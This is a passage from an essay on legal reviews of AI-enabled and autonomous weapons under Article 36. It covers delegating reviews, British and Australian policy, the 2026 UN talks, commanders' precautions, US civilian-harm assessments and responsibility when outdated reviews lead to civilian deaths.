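In the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series*, McKee and Colclough focus mainly on speed. US Army lawyers at headquarters normally review every new weapon and every substantial modification. McKee and Colclough call this central process a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with innovation at the front. In Ukraine, each side answers the other's new tactics with its own, and McKee and Colclough want the Army to change its procedures before it faces the same situation with autonomous weapons.

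One proposal is to let the lawyers who serve with combat units do the first review. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer could draft the review while soldiers experimented with a weapon, and headquarters would complete it after the Army bought the weapon. During combat operations, the Army could let lower levels approve more on their own.

Another option is to delegate certain categories of review to a theatre, the regional command that runs a campaign. Headquarters might review the basic system once, and lawyers in the theatre would then review modifications to it. McKee and Colclough also suggest defining more strictly what counts as a substantial modification.

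The Army could also speed up reviews while keeping them at headquarters. A small board there would screen requests with the help of software, including AI, and move urgent ones to the front of the queue. This would preserve the central office's expertise, but the software could delay a request by ranking it too low. Worse, it could wrongly class a request as needing no review, and a lawyer might never see it.

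Delegation has some support in law. Article 82 of the Protocol requires that commanders have access to legal advisers. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* thought that advice from such an adviser could replace a formal review of a cyber weapon. Buchan accepts that commanders can review weapons, probably with their advisers, but doubts that this will work for complex AI. People in the field may lack the technical knowledge and have no engineer to ask. He thinks a diverse team of specialists away from the battlefield may be the only way to get an accurate answer when the law is also complicated.

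A simple calculation shows what delegation does to mistakes. Suppose a supplier offers a harmful update to ten brigades, and any reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. If headquarters decides for everyone, there is a 5% chance that all ten brigades install the update. If ten brigade lawyers decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

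In both cases, half a brigade on average ends up with the bad update. Delegation makes at least one wrong approval more likely but makes it less likely that the whole army installs the bad update. This comparison assumes that a brigade lawyer is as accurate as headquarters. If brigade lawyers have no engineer to consult and each has a 15% chance of error, the chance of at least one wrong approval rises to 80%, and on average one and a half brigades install the update.

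The brigades may also reach different conclusions about the same update, which can be reasonable if one is fighting in a town and the other in a desert. But Article 36 places the duty on the state, and a state with two contradictory opinions about the same weapon in the same conditions would struggle to explain what it had determined. A brigade's lawyer may also feel pressure from a commander who wants the drones back in the air by evening.

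Of these proposals, central review of the basic system combined with theatre review of modifications looks the most promising. Theatre lawyers are close enough to the fighting to act quickly, and few enough to share engineers and keep a common record of decisions. It would help if headquarters defined a "substantial" modification in terms of test results. A theatre lawyer can easily apply a rule that any modification that raises false reports beyond a stated limit must go to headquarters, but without such a rule she has to guess what "substantial" means. Delegation does little to address learning or drift, though, because a lawyer at any level can review a change only after someone has noticed it.

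### What governments have written down

In the British directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" a recommendation. Teams must seek legal advice at the start of an AI project and "at any relevant stages throughout the programme". Once a system is in use, they must monitor its performance, and also its surroundings to make sure that it stays within the conditions its developers designed it for. If they intend to modify it, they must have procedures to ensure that it still behaves acceptably. If a system will learn in service, they should plan how to control the learning.

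These monitoring rules lead to a legal review only when combined with the ministry's 2016 promise to review a weapon again after any change in its use or capability. Monitoring should reveal the change, which should then trigger the promised review. But the project team has to make this connection and judge which stages are "relevant" enough for legal advice.

The directive is also partly aspirational. Its cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development in November 2024. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. A British programme could therefore be following this advice even if its monitoring does not yet work.

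Australian policy has broadened. According to Kwik, a paper Australia submitted to UN talks in 2018 already required a new review when existing weapons were adapted or modified. The 2024 guide adds reviews of autonomous weapons during service, apparently even if they have not been modified. But the sentence Buchan quotes is in the future tense, so it shows what the department intended in April 2024, not what its lawyers have done since.

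### Whether re-reviews actually happen

There is little public evidence that lawyers have reopened the approval of an AI weapon already in service. Kwik says that armed forces rarely adopt many of the mechanisms he recommends, including a permanent structure for reviewing weapons after fielding and a system for sharing reports between units. States keep most reviews confidential, so re-reviews may take place without becoming public. But that secrecy also makes a published policy weak evidence of what lawyers do.

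NATO's six-phase targeting cycle ends with an assessment of the attack, and under American doctrine, commanders are supposed to learn from previous operations. Yet Hathaway and Khan found that US forces devoted too few resources to collecting data after attacks, and that the process was often slow. Legal re-review would depend largely on the same data, so a rule requiring it will probably be neglected in the same way unless governments pay for better assessments.

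Some governments have become more open about how they review weapons. Buchan cites a 2022 UN paper in which Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States identified good practices, and a French proposal to exchange information on national procedures. He also cites a report by Goussac and colleagues on a March 2023 expert meeting as a sign that some states are now willing to explain their reviews. This openness can help a country set up its own reviews, but it does not show how often states repeat them.

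A ministry could publish, without revealing secrets, how many approvals its lawyers reopened each year, how many of those concerned AI, and how often the lawyers added restrictions or withdrew the approval. These figures would be much better evidence than another statement that the ministry takes its obligations seriously. Even a report of 40 re-reviews that changed nothing would be more informative, though it would raise questions about how thorough the reviews were.

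### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A new treaty could settle some of these questions. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

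Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters reporting. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations, but that majority could not overcome the objections in Geneva.

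Neither Anews nor Khaama Press mentions legal reviews in its account of the outcome. The experts may take up the subject, since Article 36 has come up often in earlier rounds of the talks. Even a non-binding text could recommend how frequently states should review a weapon that learns.

The ICRC regretted the result and still wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. Such a ban could matter more for learning weapons than any rule about reviews, because a weapon might count as unpredictable if engineers cannot say how far its behaviour may change. The state then could not use the weapon, however often lawyers reviewed it.

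Armed forces will keep fielding autonomous weapons while the experts work. If states agree on a binding protocol in 2028 or later, lawyers for its parties may have to revisit approvals they are giving now.

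## What commanders must still check in use

A legal review establishes that the armed forces could use a weapon lawfully in the conditions it was meant for. A commander must still decide whether a particular attack would be lawful, because a reviewer cannot know in advance who will be near the target at the time.

Buchan shows the difference with an ordinary firearm. Two soldiers could be carrying the same rifle, with the same favourable review. If one hears rustling and fires blindly into dense woodland, she probably commits an indiscriminate attack. The other probably does not if she hears movement and fires into similar woodland while crossing enemy territory, when intelligence reports indicate that the enemy plans to attack from there.

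### The duties at each attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I contains the main duties. People who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible precautions to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Armed forces must also take constant care to spare civilians in all their operations, including between attacks. The core of these rules is also customary law, so it binds states that are not party to the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel.

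With a decision-support system, an officer can examine each proposed target before anyone attacks it. Nobody examines each target once an autonomous weapon is active, so the commander has to do most of the verification beforehand. She can find out who is in the area, limit where and how long the weapon operates, and consider how reliably it recognises targets there. She relies largely on the tests used in the legal review to judge that reliability. If those tests were run on an older version, she may take every precaution she can think of and still misjudge how reliable the weapon is.

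Article 82 gives commanders access to a legal adviser, who can ask which version the lawyers reviewed and under what conditions they approved it, but the adviser may have very little time. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI model has recommended. Her legal officer has 30 seconds to advise her.

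The article proposes five questions for the legal officer to ask, starting with whether the evidence identifies a lawful target "independent of the AI". This is a good first question because three intelligence reports that seem to confirm a target add little evidence if the same model produced all three.

### Conditions that reviewers pass to commanders

Buchan calls legal review a "dyadic process", meaning that it has two parties. Reviewers decide whether the armed forces can use the weapon lawfully and tell commanders how to do so. For example, the checklist for his machine-gun vehicle limits the vehicle to low speed, stable ground and good weather, because it distinguishes combatants from civilians well in those conditions.

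A condition can also be a procedure. Buchan discusses Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes so the military can attack them there. He thinks a review must warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack. He thinks the review should also remind them to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present, or using a less destructive bomb.

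Suppose engineers now update the armed vehicle. These invented figures show how often it mistakes a civilian for a combatant:

| Version | Slow, stable ground, good weather | Fast, unstable ground, bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 0.1% | 3% |
| Updated | 1% | 1% |

If engineers test both settings equally, the average error rate they measure falls from 1.55% to 1%, and they can truthfully report an improvement. But a commander who follows the checklist written before the update uses the vehicle only in the first setting, where it now makes ten times as many mistakes as it did before.

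Some conditions set by a legal review still apply after a software update. If a reviewer bars an incendiary weapon from use against people because of the burns it causes, new targeting software is no reason to lift the ban. The duty to estimate civilian harm before attacking a home also remains. Only conditions based on how a particular version performed in tests expire, so reviewers should mark those with the version number.

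The article on The Cove suggests that, before a strike, the operator say aloud which model made the recommendation, its confidence level and where its data came from, and that the commander acknowledge each item. Staff would also flag recommendations from recently updated models. The flag would not stop a strike, but it would change the paperwork and could trigger a review afterwards. That seems too weak if nobody has retested the new version in local conditions. In that case, the flag should at least require the commander to confirm the target without the model's help.

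### Assessment in deployment

Kwik wants commanders to be able to act faster than his iterative review allows. Units would use surveillance to find out how each attack affected civilians, and share their reports with neighbouring units and headquarters. Commanders would restrict or suspend the system if the reports gave them reason to.

Kwik tests this on his hypothetical drones, which misread regional clothing. The platoon commanders could learn by pooling their reports that the drones kept misidentifying local civilians, but not that a textile pattern seen from one angle was the cause. Kwik considers four responses. One commander stops using the drone. Another uses it only after surveillance finds no local civilians in the area. A third keeps it for defence against counterattacks where no civilians are present. He accepts these three.

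Kwik rejects the fourth, in which a commander flies the drone whenever nobody nearby is wearing distinctive clothing. This commander has guessed the cause correctly, but he has no evidence, and civilians would be harmed if he were wrong. Kwik wants commanders to act on the broadest plausible explanation until somebody establishes a narrower one. They must act even if their own drones have never failed, because every drone runs the same software.

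If a commander grounds the drone out of caution and uses artillery instead, civilians may be in more danger than before, a risk Kwik mentions only briefly. The commander has to compare the faulty system with whatever would replace it.

The scheme also depends heavily on reporting. Suppose six similar incidents occur and headquarters would recognise a pattern after three reports. If each incident has an even chance of being reported, headquarters receives at least three reports about 66% of the time. If the chance is one in five, that falls to about 10%.

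### What American records show

In *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), law professor Oona Hathaway and investigative journalist Azmat Khan examined how well the US military assessed harm to civilians after its own air strikes. They analysed more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, which Khan had obtained by suing the Pentagon. The military had judged just over 200 of the reports credible, meaning it found that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

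Investigators visited a strike site in only one of the cases, and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only one other. They relied mainly on aerial video, which often lasted seconds or minutes and could not show people under roofs or rubble. Generally, nobody was assigned to look for civilian harm unless someone reported it.

Khan, reporting on the ground for the *New York Times*, found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged. In its records, the military attributed 4% of credible cases to misidentified targets, but at the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17%. This matters for AI because a faulty classifier would misidentify targets, and the official records seem to have understated that error.

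The military rarely tried to learn from the cases it accepted. Just under 12% of them led to a full investigation, and only about a quarter included any further review, recommendations or lessons learned. In one case, a task force bombed a supposed explosives factory that was more likely a cotton gin. The assessment recommended against a full investigation because one would not "illuminate any new information or lessons learned".

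Records could also be hard to get. After a 2017 strike in Mosul, an assessing officer was about to reject a report of casualties because the few seconds of video he had showed none. He kept asking for the rest, and when he got it, he saw civilians caught in the blast. The logs that Kwik wants AI systems to make would help only if someone kept them and handed them over.

These findings are about strikes that people planned, and the records end in early 2018. The abstract of *“Mistakes” in War* limits its criticism to "the period examined". Practice may have improved since, but a ministry that relies on field assessments to correct an old legal review should have to show that its assessments now work.

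### Whether commanders can carry this burden

All this seems to shift the burden of checking from specialists who have months to officers who have minutes. The article on The Cove objects that Australian commanders must answer for recommendations from systems "they neither built nor reviewed". Buchan also doubts that commanders and their advisers always have the technical knowledge to review complex AI. A platoon commander can't be expected to explain a classifier's mistake if engineers can't explain it.

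One reply is that commanders need to be told of changes and given limits they can apply, neither of which requires technical insight. A pilot can obey an order not to fly above a certain speed without knowing which part of the wing has cracked. Likewise, a commander can act on a message that version 4.2 is now installed, confuses plated tractors with tanks, and must not be used near farms until further notice. She can also follow Kwik's rule about the broadest plausible explanation without knowing what went wrong inside the software.

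I think this reply is right for most updates, because someone knows about the update and can send the message. Most of the expertise stays with the engineers and lawyers who write the message.

Notifying commanders of changes fails when nobody knows that anything has changed, as when a system learns gradually or the enemy adopts a new disguise. The commander may then be the first person able to discover the problem, and she will have had no warning. For a system that learns, a promise to notify commanders does little good unless somebody is measuring its behaviour.

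A limit set in a legal review fails when the commander cannot tell whether it applies. A commander can check a vehicle's speed, but not whether the people ahead resemble those in the training data. If a reviewer can express a limit only in terms the commander can't check, the reviewer should restrict the weapon more crudely, for example by keeping it out of towns.

Updates made by allies create another difficulty. In the scenario on The Cove, the model belongs to a partner country, which may update it without telling the Australians. The article calls on the Australian defence department to define when an updated or replaced decision-support model needs a new legal review. That would help only if the partner also agreed to report its updates.

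### Responsibility when harm follows

If the updated vehicle kills civilians while its commander is following the old checklist, the state and the commander may be responsible for different things, and the outdated review affects each of them differently.

A civilian's death does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. Hathaway and Khan discuss legal scholar Marko Milanovic's view that the laws of war appear to excuse a mistake of fact if it was honest and reasonable. An honest but unreasonable mistake would violate the duty to take feasible precautions. His example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The crew believed they were attacking a Yugoslav military supply office because they were using an outdated map, an explanation that China rejected. Milanovic considers the mistake honest but probably unreasonable, since there were many feasible ways to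 avoid it.

An outdated legal review is much like that map. The crew may have had good reason to trust what they received, but the organisation that supplied it could have checked. A state can hardly claim ignorance of an update its own engineers installed, even if the commander never heard about it. Its strongest defence would be that nobody could feasibly have detected the change.

If the state violated the law, it owes full reparation, which can include compensation and an acknowledgement of the wrong, even if nobody is convicted. The state may also have violated Article 36 by failing to review a materially changed weapon, but that is a separate breach and could occur without harm to anyone. A new review would not excuse an attack on a target that nobody had properly verified.

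Criminal responsibility depends on what the individual knew or intended. Hathaway and Khan show that several international courts have accepted recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Others apply a stricter test based on the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The ICRC says negligence is not enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

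A commander who reasonably relied on the checklist and knew nothing of the update would probably have committed no crime because, as Kwik points out, the mental element is missing if the decision-maker did not know about the risk. But if she has been warned that the vehicle now misidentifies civilians and still uses it among them without any further precaution, the old approval is a poor defence and a court might find her reckless.

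Her superiors may also be responsible under Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol if they fail to prevent violations by their subordinates. These articles fit a software fault awkwardly, because a subordinate who reasonably trusted a faulty vehicle may not have committed a violation. The official who forgot to pass on the update is also unlikely to face a criminal court, though the armed forces could discipline him.

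This can leave a pattern of deaths with no individual to convict. Hathaway, who wrote the paper's proposals for reform without Khan, argues that expanding individual criminal liability would not reduce errors caused by faulty systems. She would put more weight on the state's duty to correct those systems. A footnote in the paper leaves open whether states must detect and fix mistakes by military AI. Her argument seems at least as strong for AI, because convicting one commander would leave the same fault in every other vehicle that runs the software.
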